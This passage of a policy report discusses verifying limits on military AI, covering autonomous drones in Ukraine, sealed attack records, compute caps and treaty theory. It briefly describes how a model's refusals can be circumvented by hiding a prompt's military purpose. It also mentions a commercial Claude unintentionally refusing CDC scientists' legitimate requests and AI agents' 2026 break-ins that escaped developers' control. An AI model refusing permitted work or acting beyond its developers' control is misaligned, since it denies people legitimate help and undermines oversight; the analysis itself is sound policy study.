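According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its models were purely contractual. Once a model is delivered to a military network, the company can't see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The government version of Claude records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitoring software can't block anything.

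If an officer used Claude to choose targets for an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably learn about it only from a whistleblower or the press. The company could then go to court or refuse to supply the next model, but the copy already on the network would keep working.

A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and the model would then refuse them on any network. Some refusals are unintended. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit counted such refusals as evidence that Claude might fail in a military operation.

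But refusals would be an unreliable barrier against autonomous weapons. A program could prompt the model to identify the vehicles in a picture without disclosing that a missile would act on the answer. The military tests each new model before approving it, so it could reject one that refused too much. After the September ruling, a company that trains its restrictions into a model also gives the government a legal reason to exclude it. Putting the restrictions only in the contract avoids some of that risk, but the company can't tell whether the military is following them.

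A company's refusal to sell has a limited effect if its competitors are willing to. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the break. Its terms reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Still, the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, which suggests it couldn't replace the model immediately. One company's refusal might delay a military project by months, and longer if its model were much better than the alternatives.

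Many autonomous weapons don't need a model like Claude, because a weapons maker could train its own model to recognize tanks or people. Restrictions by companies like Anthropic matter more for systems in which a large general model plans attacks or directs many weapons at once.

Another objection to supplier limits is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a vendor of critical AI should not reserve control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which even the California ruling allows, but a weaker reason to punish the company. Henderson warned that contractors will now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.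 Other suppliers may decide that asking for limits is too dangerous.

Congress could avoid this problem by writing the limit into law. A statute requiring human approval of each attack on people would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and elected officials would set the limit.

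## How a limit on autonomous weapons would be checked

A rule that a person must approve every attack is hard to check, because a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't can be the same machine with different software. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes weapons that can already find, track and rank targets but fire only after a "go" signal. Changing a setting might be enough to make such a weapon fully autonomous.

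Inspecting the weapons' software wouldn't be enough to verify compliance. Armies would consider it far too intrusive, and Altmann (2024) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that the owner could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian companies encrypt their drones' software to stop Russia from copying it. Inspectors would therefore need the decryption keys too.

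Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, though the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, which a warhead gives off whether or not its owner wants it to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable method exists for AI. An autonomous mode that is switched off gives off no signal that inspectors could measure.

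A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, since inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and the points where weapons attach. Altmann would prefer such a ban but thinks it is too late, because around 40 countries already own armed drones. The ban would also work poorly for the smallest drones, since Ukrainian soldiers can turn the same one into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by swapping parts.

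### What the war in Ukraine has shown

Most of the documented autonomy in Ukraine begins after a person has chosen the target. The pilot marks it on a screen, and software keeps it in view and steers toward it. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near the village of Borysivka, where jamming had already brought down two ordinary attack drones. A crew sent a semi-autonomous drone called a Bumblebee, checked its camera picture against a map to confirm that a warehouse was the target, and handed control to the software. The drone lost its link near the ground but kept going and exploded against the outer wall.

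Jamming explains much of the demand for autonomy. When an army floods the drone's radio frequencies with noise, the pilot loses the video feed and control of the drone, often just before impact. Some drones also lose their satellite link when they dive steeply, as a Ukrainian former drone pilot explains in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. CSIS estimates that self-steering drones hit their targets 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for other drones. One or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine.

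A rule requiring constant human control would therefore restrict an army most where the enemy jams most. A rule that a person must choose the target would restrict it much less, because a drone that locks on to a marked target already complies. But that may change as jamming spreads. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, expects jamming to cover all of Russia and Ukraine eventually. In an interview reported by Gwara Media (2026), he says Russia's long-range drones will then start using AI to identify targets as well.

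Drones that choose their own targets are rarer, and the evidence for them is weaker. The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six drones that had cameras but no antennas and sent no radio signals. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers inside, with terrain images and code showing which kinds of objects the software would attack. They believe operators chose the gas station and the drone then picked a target there, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone never reached its target because it failed to get around a nearby building.

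All of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. They showed reporters two other drones with the same computers, but the *Times* article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The computer alone would prove little, since it could also steer a drone toward a target that a person had marked. The code is better evidence, but investigators could read it only because it wasn't encrypted.

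Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) relates another claim, about Ukraine's own forces. In June 2026 the drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told *New Scientist* that a Ukrainian unit had tested fully autonomous drones near Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. In his account, the drones flew 3 to 5 km and then attacked whatever they found in a set area. They sent back no pictures, so the unit flew piloted drones over the area afterward and concluded that the test had killed several soldiers and destroyed a truck. Kokhanovskyi wasn't there himself, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats the story as unconfirmed.

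| Case | What people chose | What the machine reportedly did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 (Turkish Kargu-2 drone) | Unknown | May have attacked people by itself | A UN report without details |
| Chasiv Yar, around 2024 | An area | Searched for targets and attacked them | A manufacturer's secondhand account |
| Borysivka, 2025 | One building | Finished the attack without a link | Crew's account and video from a second drone |
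| Russian V2U drones | Unknown | Chose targets and flew in coordinated groups | Ukrainian analysis of captured drones |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A gas station | Chose an object at the station | Wreckage and code examined by Ukrainian experts |

Even perfect evidence might not settle the Zaporizhzhia case, because the UN expert group's definition makes an exception when planners choose a specific group of targets. A government could argue that its officers chose the gas station and the software only decided where to hit it.

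Nobody has published a reliable count of autonomous attacks. In 2024, Ukrainian factories made nearly 2 million drones of all kinds, and Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with some AI functions. CSIS concluded from its interviews that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield, but the attacks of 2026 suggest this has changed. Ukrainian policy seems unsettled. Company sources told *New Scientist* in June that the government forbids AI in the final stage of an attack. By the end of July, former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov had said that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Crimea that select targets on their own.

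### Legal reviews and limits that outsiders can see

The oldest check is the legal review that governments must conduct before they adopt a new weapon. It could stop an army from buying a drone that can't tell a truck from an ambulance, and the records would later show what officials knew about the risk. In 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published realistic scenarios that reviewers could use to test a weapon on paper. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) describes them as a reference tool for governments. But each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and a review covers only the software in use at the time.

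The Red Cross wants to limit the area, duration and scale of autonomous attacks. Outsiders can check some physical limits without seeing any software. Inspectors could estimate a drone's maximum range from its size and battery, and count the launchers at a base. This would help them verify a ban on long-range types, but they would learn little about how an army uses a drone that can fly farther than the rules allow.

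A treaty could also require every armed drone to carry a working radio link or control cable. The Zaporizhzhia drones would have broken that rule, as anyone could have seen from the wreckage. But the presence of an antenna doesn't prove that anyone is using it. The rule would also need an exception for cruise missiles, which fly without an operator to coordinates that a person picked.

Violations of a limit on targets leave evidence at the site of the attack. If autonomous weapons were allowed to strike only objects that are military by nature, a burned-out gas station would look like a violation. But investigators would still have to show that the weapon was autonomous, since the limit wouldn't apply to piloted drones. They could also misidentify the intended target, because a drone that misses may hit something its software would never have chosen.

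Altmann suggests that governments exchange photographs and dimensions of their uncrewed weapons, open their bases to inspection and let observers watch maneuvers, as European countries did under Cold War-era agreements on conventional forces. In battle, observers could look for reactions too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could steer. These signs would justify an inquiry but prove little on their own, since a pilot can mark several targets in advance and let the drones finish the attacks.

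He and Gubrud also expected large test programs to be hard to hide. That was reasonable in 2013, but a test during a war looks like any other attack until someone examines the wreckage. Ukraine says Russia has been testing its autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026.

### Controls on components

Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images and adapt free vision software. The finished program often runs on a hobbyist computer such as the Raspberry Pi, according to a *New York Times* report in the AI Incident Database.

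Export controls on such parts have not kept them out of Russia. The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the computers in Russia but can't track every one that dealers resell. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same model in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after the West had imposed sweeping restrictions. Ukraine estimates that about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China.

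Markings on a part can help investigators trace it to a dealer, and controls may raise its price, but neither can show whether the finished drone waits for a person's approval before attacking. A ban on small computers with cameras would also cover farm robots and warehouse machines.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking after an attack whether a person ordered it, since nobody can prove in advance that a drone has no autonomous mode. Their treaty would ban autonomous weapons, except for defenses against incoming missiles and shells that leave no time for a human decision. It would also require armies to record every attack by a remotely operated weapon, and an international organization would check the records.

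The army would keep the recording. A small device at the control station, called a "glass box" because its design is public, would calculate a hash of the recording and store it with the exact time. The hash would expose any later change to the recording. A second glass box on the weapon would log when the weapon fired. Inspectors would collect the hashes regularly but would see the recordings only if they asked for them later. A thief who stole the hashes would learn nothing about the attacks.

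Altmann would let the organization pick some attacks at random. If 1% of the recorded attacks lacked a proper human decision, a random sample of 230 records would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99^230 ≈ 0.90

Sampling attack records would catch careless violations more reliably than deliberate ones. A government that used an autonomous weapon on purpose would leave the attack out of its records, so inspectors could not sample it. They would have to start from wreckage, witnesses or video and ask why the attack had no code.

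The plan also dates from a time when armed drones were mostly large, reusable aircraft. Altmann says the equipment would cost very little compared with the weapons, which is true of a drone worth millions of dollars. But Ukraine makes millions of cheap piloted drones a year, and inspectors couldn't visit a glass box on each one. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann suggests that the drone send its data to the control station before impact and the station store both codes. Inspectors would then visit control stations instead of drones, though a front line has many control stations too.

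### A disputed strike under a human approval rule

Suppose two countries at war have both joined such a treaty. At 14:32, a small attack drone from country A destroys a bus in country B and kills the passengers. B claims that the drone chose the bus by itself, but A says that an operator chose it.

To support A's account, the record would have to contain:

- the video and other data that the operator saw before the attack;
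- a view of the console with the operator's hands on the controls;
- the commands that the operator gave, with their exact times;
- the identities of the operator and the responsible commander;
- the data that the drone sent back before impact.

The times of the operator's order and the drone's final dive matter most. If the operator marked the bus at 14:31:40 and the drone began its dive at 14:31:45, the order could have caused the attack, but not if the dive began first.

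B would have to take its evidence to the treaty organization, because it could not demand the recording directly. The organization would ask A for the recording once it no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps several months later. It would then recalculate the recording's hash and compare it with the stored one.

| A's response | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The record matches the code | Nobody has altered the recording since the attack, and an operator gave the order it shows |
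| The record doesn't match | Someone altered or damaged the recording |
| A has no record or code | A failed to record the attack, or the drone belonged to someone else |
| A refuses | A broke its duty to cooperate |

A refusal would not prove that the drone was autonomous, because the video might reveal where A's operators work or how they find targets. It might also show that an officer saw civilians on the bus and approved the strike anyway, so a recording that clears A of using an autonomous weapon could help convict that officer of a war crime. To deter refusal, a treaty would have to count it as a violation in itself, whatever the reason.

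Even with a matching record, an operator might have approved whatever the software suggested after a second's glance. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. Investigators could check what was on the screen but not how carefully anyone looked at it. If jamming cut the link after the operator marked the bus, the recording would show his choice but not whether the drone stayed with that bus or switched to another vehicle. Altmann says that self-destructing weapons and possible ways of cheating need more study, and that the whole system still has to be developed and tested.

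Countries might also hesitate to ask for a check. Baker and colleagues note that no challenge inspection has ever taken place under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For autonomous weapons, no organization has the power to demand records, and the UN group dropped traceability from its text. Altmann thinks governments could start voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary keeping the codes. An army accused of an autonomous attack could then release the recording and have the intermediary confirm it was genuine.

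### Armed groups and criminals

Treaty inspectors visit governments, but an armed group has no declared bases to inspect and would not install a glass box. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless governments prohibit them, according to Anews. Cheap computers and free software make this plausible. Autonomous functions also reduce the skill an attacker needs, since soldiers can learn to use drones with these functions in half an hour to a day.

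A treaty could still affect these groups through their suppliers. Gubrud and Altmann would forbid governments to transfer autonomous weapons or help others to do so, and would require each country to punish violations under its own law. Human Rights Watch (2020) wants a treaty to cover development and production as well as use. Police could then arrest someone for building such a weapon, even if it had not yet been used in an attack. These measures would work best against military weapons that leak from arsenals or that a government gives to an allied militia. They would do much less to stop a few people from modifying a commercial drone at home, where only ordinary police work is likely to find them.

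### Rules that work without inspectors

Some weapons bans have held without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on dumdum (expanding) bullets, on fragments that X-rays can't detect, and on blinding lasers. Armies write such rules into their manuals and teach them to recruits, and their lawyers stop the purchase of forbidden weapons. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions require members to report on their stockpiles and punish violations at home, and independent researchers check compliance each year and publish their findings.

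A ban on autonomous weapons could work partly the same way. A large army can't easily train thousands of soldiers to use a forbidden weapon without someone revealing it. Commanders also have reasons to keep a person in charge. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could develop an error and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

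The bans on dumdum bullets and blinding lasers are poor guides to how a ban on autonomous drones would work. Armies lost little by giving those weapons up, and doctors can recognize the injuries they cause. A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone, and the autonomous version may be the only one that can operate through jamming. The Biological Weapons Convention is a less reassuring precedent, since it has no formal verification and Baker and colleagues call its violation notorious.

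Weak verification may also keep a treaty from coming into force. Altmann notes that the United States Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999 after a debate in which verification was a major issue, but adds that opponents of arms control sometimes use verification concerns as a pretext. An American commission on AI and national security has called limits on AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

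The amount of verification needed depends on what a cheater could gain. Gubrud and Altmann think that records, inspections and investigations would be enough for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people or ordinary military targets. They expect that stronger measures would be needed for weapons that could threaten the strategic balance, such as swarms built to destroy major weapon systems, and they leave those measures to later agreements.

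## Which of these proposals could be carried out

Countries seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so. Political scientists have compared the agreements that worked with the many that failed. Their findings suggest that a cap on very large training runs would be easier to verify than a limit on autonomous weapons, but that the main military powers are unlikely to accept either soon. National laws are easier to pass than international agreements, but they are also easier to reverse.

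### Inspections that reveal too much

A country that wants to prove it isn't cheating can let inspectors go anywhere. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries seldom do this because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating also learn things that would help an enemy in a war, such as where the country's defenses are weak. An agreement needs monitoring that is close enough to expose cheating but limited enough to keep the inspected country safe, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

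In their mathematical model, one country could secretly build a weapon while another watches it. Leaving out a discount for later gains, the first country keeps its promise if:

[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c

p is the chance that a secret project succeeds within a given period, and d is the chance that monitors notice a project that hasn't succeeded yet. The bracket is the total chance that the other country finds out, since a finished weapon also reveals the project. S is the most the other country can offer as a reward for compliance, out of what both countries save by not arming or fighting. G is how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than if it is caught and punished, and c is the project's cost.

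Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and c is 1. If the project has a 10% chance of success per period, monitors need only an 11% chance of noticing it, but they need a 71% chance if the project's chance of success is 30%. Fast violations therefore require much closer monitoring than slow ones, and how fast a violation can happen depends heavily on the compute cap. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI cap in a month but would need 79 years to exceed 10^27 FLOP.

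Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of inspections that revealed too much is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was still hiding something, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

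The INF Treaty of 1987 is a more hopeful case. In the first round of negotiations, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. Inspectors could use a sensor at a missile factory to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of the legal ones. The trusted cluster proposed for compute inspections has the same purpose.

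Countries can avoid the problem by limiting only what they can see from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could count the hulls. The same governments failed to agree to limit aircraft, partly because a factory for civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers.

### Why some bans held

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines attempts to limit weapons, from ancient rules against poison to modern treaties, and concludes that their success depends most on the weapon's military value. Governments rarely give up a weapon that wins battles, however horrible it is, which is why they kept nuclear weapons but mostly gave up poison gas. A ban also works better if it draws a clear line, countries can see whether others are complying, and only a few countries have to agree.

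Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter very little. Countries broke binding treaties by using gas in the First World War and bombing undefended cities in the Second, yet they have kept some informal agreements. According to Scharre and Lamberth, an army in wartime holds back mainly because it fears the enemy will respond in kind. If they are right, whether the UN instrument of 2028 is binding matters less than whether the United States and Russia accept its content.

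Three cases show how these conditions combine:

- **Chemical weapons.** A declaration of 1899 banned shells filled with gas, so Germany released gas from canisters instead. A broader ban on use followed in 1925, without inspections, and several powers declared that it would not bind them if an enemy broke it. In the Second World War, Germany used gas extensively, but never against countries that could retaliate in kind. The ban has mostly held since, although Syria's Bashar al-Assad used gas against his own people, who could not retaliate.
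- **Biological weapons.** The convention of 1972 bans these weapons completely but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons program for years. A clear line and low military value were not enough when a violator could hide the work in ordinary-looking laboratories.
- **Nuclear tests.** In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which others could detect from far away. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so those stayed legal and continued for decades.

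The nuclear case suggests starting a compute agreement with the runs that are easiest to detect, even if it leaves smaller ones unregulated. The chemical case is less encouraging for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Fear of retaliation might restrain two armies that have such drones, but it would not protect a population that has none, and massacres of civilians are among the main dangers the ban is meant to prevent.

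Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans tend to last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some situations. Governments once permitted submarines and bombers but tried to restrict their targets, and the restrictions collapsed in wartime. Most of the expert group's text on autonomous weapons consists of rules of this kind. Scharre and Lamberth discuss a complete ban on armed small drones as one option, but it is probably too late for that or for the wider ban that Altmann would prefer.

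### Drones and chips in the "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tested a related theory on 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely if the two uses look alike, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems fall into what they call a "dead zone", where they found only one agreement, the flawed Biological Weapons Convention.

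Anti-satellite weapons entered the dead zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe classify drones as being in the dead zone since 2006, and a drone with a hidden autonomous mode is even harder to classify than a spacecraft.

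They expect AI to end up there too, and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". This prediction fits software in weapons better than it fits large clusters. Their data leave out technologies that are only components, such as microprocessors, so they did not test whether governments can count chips.

Nuclear energy may be a closer comparison for clusters. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, but it is separate from a country's army, so inspectors learn little else there. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but their country still accepted inspections. Like nuclear plants, frontier clusters are few and large. But they also hold the secrets of some of the world's most valuable companies, and the same chips can do military work. They probably fall between nuclear plants and the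 dead zone, and will move toward the dead zone as armies use them more.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behavior instead of possession. Other states can then detect violations, but only after the damage is done. The American and Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents is a modest step toward such rules.

### The proposals side by side

The table applies these tests to the main proposals. Its entries on gains are judgments, because nobody knows how much a secret training run would be worth.

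| Proposal | Who must agree | What officials count | Can others see a violation? | What a violator gains | How fast technology weakens the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties above a compute threshold | One legislature | FLOP used for a model | Only by checking the developer's own figures | Lower costs and less scrutiny | The threshold may be ten times too high after two and a half years |
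| Export controls with location checks | The United States, plus allies that make chips and tools | Chips and their locations | Sometimes, but a silent chip needs a visit | Chips that a rival wanted to withhold | As fast as China learns to make its own chips |
| Training cap of 10^24 FLOP | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Training runs, and clusters above 16 H100s | Rarely, if the chips are missing from the register | Possibly a decisive lead in AI | The same model may need a third as much compute each year |
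| Training cap of 10^27 FLOP | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Training runs and very large clusters | Usually, by satellite and from power use | Possibly a decisive lead in AI | At the same rate |
| Inference-only chips | The United States, China and makers of key parts | Chips that can train models | Usually at factories, rarely for older chips | A lead over everyone who paused | A secret project might escape satellites after two years |
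| Cap on research's share of compute | One government or the leading companies | Chip-hours by purpose | Only with auditors inside the company | Faster research than its competitors | Companies may regain their old research compute in 15 months |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | The countries that build and use them | Weapons by type of target | Sometimes from wreckage, but not from an unused drone | Drones that can hunt people despite jamming | Already weak, since the computer costs a few hundred dollars |
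| Human approval of every attack | The countries that build and use them | Records of attacks | Only with sealed records, which still need development | Attacks that continue without a radio link | Faster as jamming spreads |
| National weapons policies and company terms | One government or one company | Official approvals and contract clauses | Hardly ever | Quicker deployment or more sales | Politics matters more than technology |

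The rules that need the fewest signatures depend most on what companies and armies report about themselves. The cap of 10^27 FLOP is the easiest limit on training to check, but it might not stay that way. If regulators lowered it threefold a year to keep up with better algorithms, after 1.9 years it would be:

10^27 ÷ 3^1.9 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the largest that satellites might miss, can perform that much computation in a year. Regulators could leave the cap at 10^27 and still detect violations, but the models allowed under it would become more capable every year.

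### The dispute over priorities

Aguirre and others want to begin with autonomous weapons, because most governments already support rules and a treaty would set a precedent for AI. This plan depends on support from the countries whose behavior would have to change, and most of them haven't given it so far. In October 2026, 163 governments voted for negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules at the Review Conference a month later. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists the seven countries that proposed a treaty there, none of which is a major military power. Procedural disputes even kept the conference from reviewing how countries were carrying out the existing convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

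There is some evidence that one treaty helps the next. Scharre and Lamberth think that the landmine ban probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible, and that modern bans on chemical and biological weapons built on the old taboo against poison. But in these cases the later weapons closely resembled the earlier ones, while a drone has little in common with a data center. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be worth having if it made attacks on civilians harder, but it is doubtful that it would help bring about a compute cap.

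People who would regulate compute first argue that advanced AI is a larger danger than autonomous weapons and that clusters leave physical traces. Their case holds only if dangerous models keep needing large clusters and the United States and China want a limit. Frontier models still seem to need large clusters, as training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips. But the two governments do not seem to want a limit, since the dialogue they announced in September does not restrict any training run. People also disagree about how much larger the danger is. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of their systems, but not that a system could keep control permanently.

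Political conditions can change faster than verification technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near disaster could lead rivals to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Vaynman, who worked on both studies of inspections, argues in a 2026 book that changes in leadership and social unrest can also make adversaries more willing to sign an agreement. Nobody can choose when such an opportunity will arise, which supports Jeremie Harris's advice to prepare the means of enforcement now.

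Others would start with national laws and company commitments because treaties take too long. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained after the November conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Domestic measures are a better choice only if governments and companies keep their limits when those limits work against their interests, and their record is mixed. The EU and California have laws in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. But President Trump revoked the first American compute threshold, his administration abandoned the diffusion rule, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions. The companies' own pauses lasted weeks. Baker and colleagues describe American and Chinese lawmakers backing away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind each other.

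Domestic rules can't restrain a foreign competitor, but a treaty on compute would need such rules, as the alert channel does. Passing them first would therefore delay a treaty very little, and they would still be useful if no treaty followed.

Skeptics expect every international limit to fail because rivals will cheat. Writing about arms control in general, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile countries won't limit weapons they consider critical, and that the US government is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI gives governments further reasons to cheat because it could bring them economic as well as military power, while chemical weapons offered little of either. A Cipher Brief commentary on an open letter by more than 100 robotics and AI company executives warns that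 a weapons ban might also constrain the countries that obey it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement with good enough monitoring doesn't need trust, because the other side would detect cheating and respond before the cheater gained much. This depends on the other side actually responding, which NIPP doubts. The history of the INF Treaty supports that doubt. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 but withdrew only in 2019. A five-year delay would be far too long for a training cap that a violator could exceed in a month.

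No treaty limits AI training or autonomous weapons yet, so there is no compliance record to examine. The recent record of other agreements is poor. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, a nuclear treaty, in 2023, after the INF, Open Skies and European conventional forces treaties had already broken down. The skeptics are probably right that a binding deal between great powers would fail under present conditions. Their argument is weaker against domestic laws or research on verification, because neither requires trusting a rival.

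### Whether work on one limit helps the other

Diplomats and specialists in the law of war do most of the work on autonomous weapons, while compute verification mainly needs chip engineers and security researchers, so the two efforts draw largely on different people. They still compete for the attention of heads of state, and the United States and China have only one new dialogue on AI in which to raise either subject.

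Some monitoring methods would apply to both compute clusters and autonomous weapons. Shavit's design for training runs and Gubrud and Altmann's design for drone attacks both rely on stored hashes of secret records, and both need an organization that rivals trust to handle sensitive evidence. Coe and Vaynman name a neutral monitor as one way to ease the conflict between transparency and security, provided neither side can plant spies in it. Testing sealed records on a few thousand drone attacks would be an inexpensive way to find out whether governments would accept such an arrangement.

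A weak result in one field could also hurt the other. If the UN process ends in 2028 with a voluntary text that each government interprets for itself, opponents of a compute treaty will cite it as proof that AI agreements don't work.

The military use of large models may be the most important link between regulating compute and regulating autonomous weapons. If armies plan operations on the same clusters that companies use for training, compute inspectors could learn military secrets, and governments would have the same reason to exclude them that Saddam Hussein had at his palaces. Limits on the use of general-purpose models in weapons would therefore make clusters easier to inspect. Governments could also keep military work at separate sites, but a compute treaty would have to limit the number of chips there, or those sites would be the obvious place to train a forbidden model.
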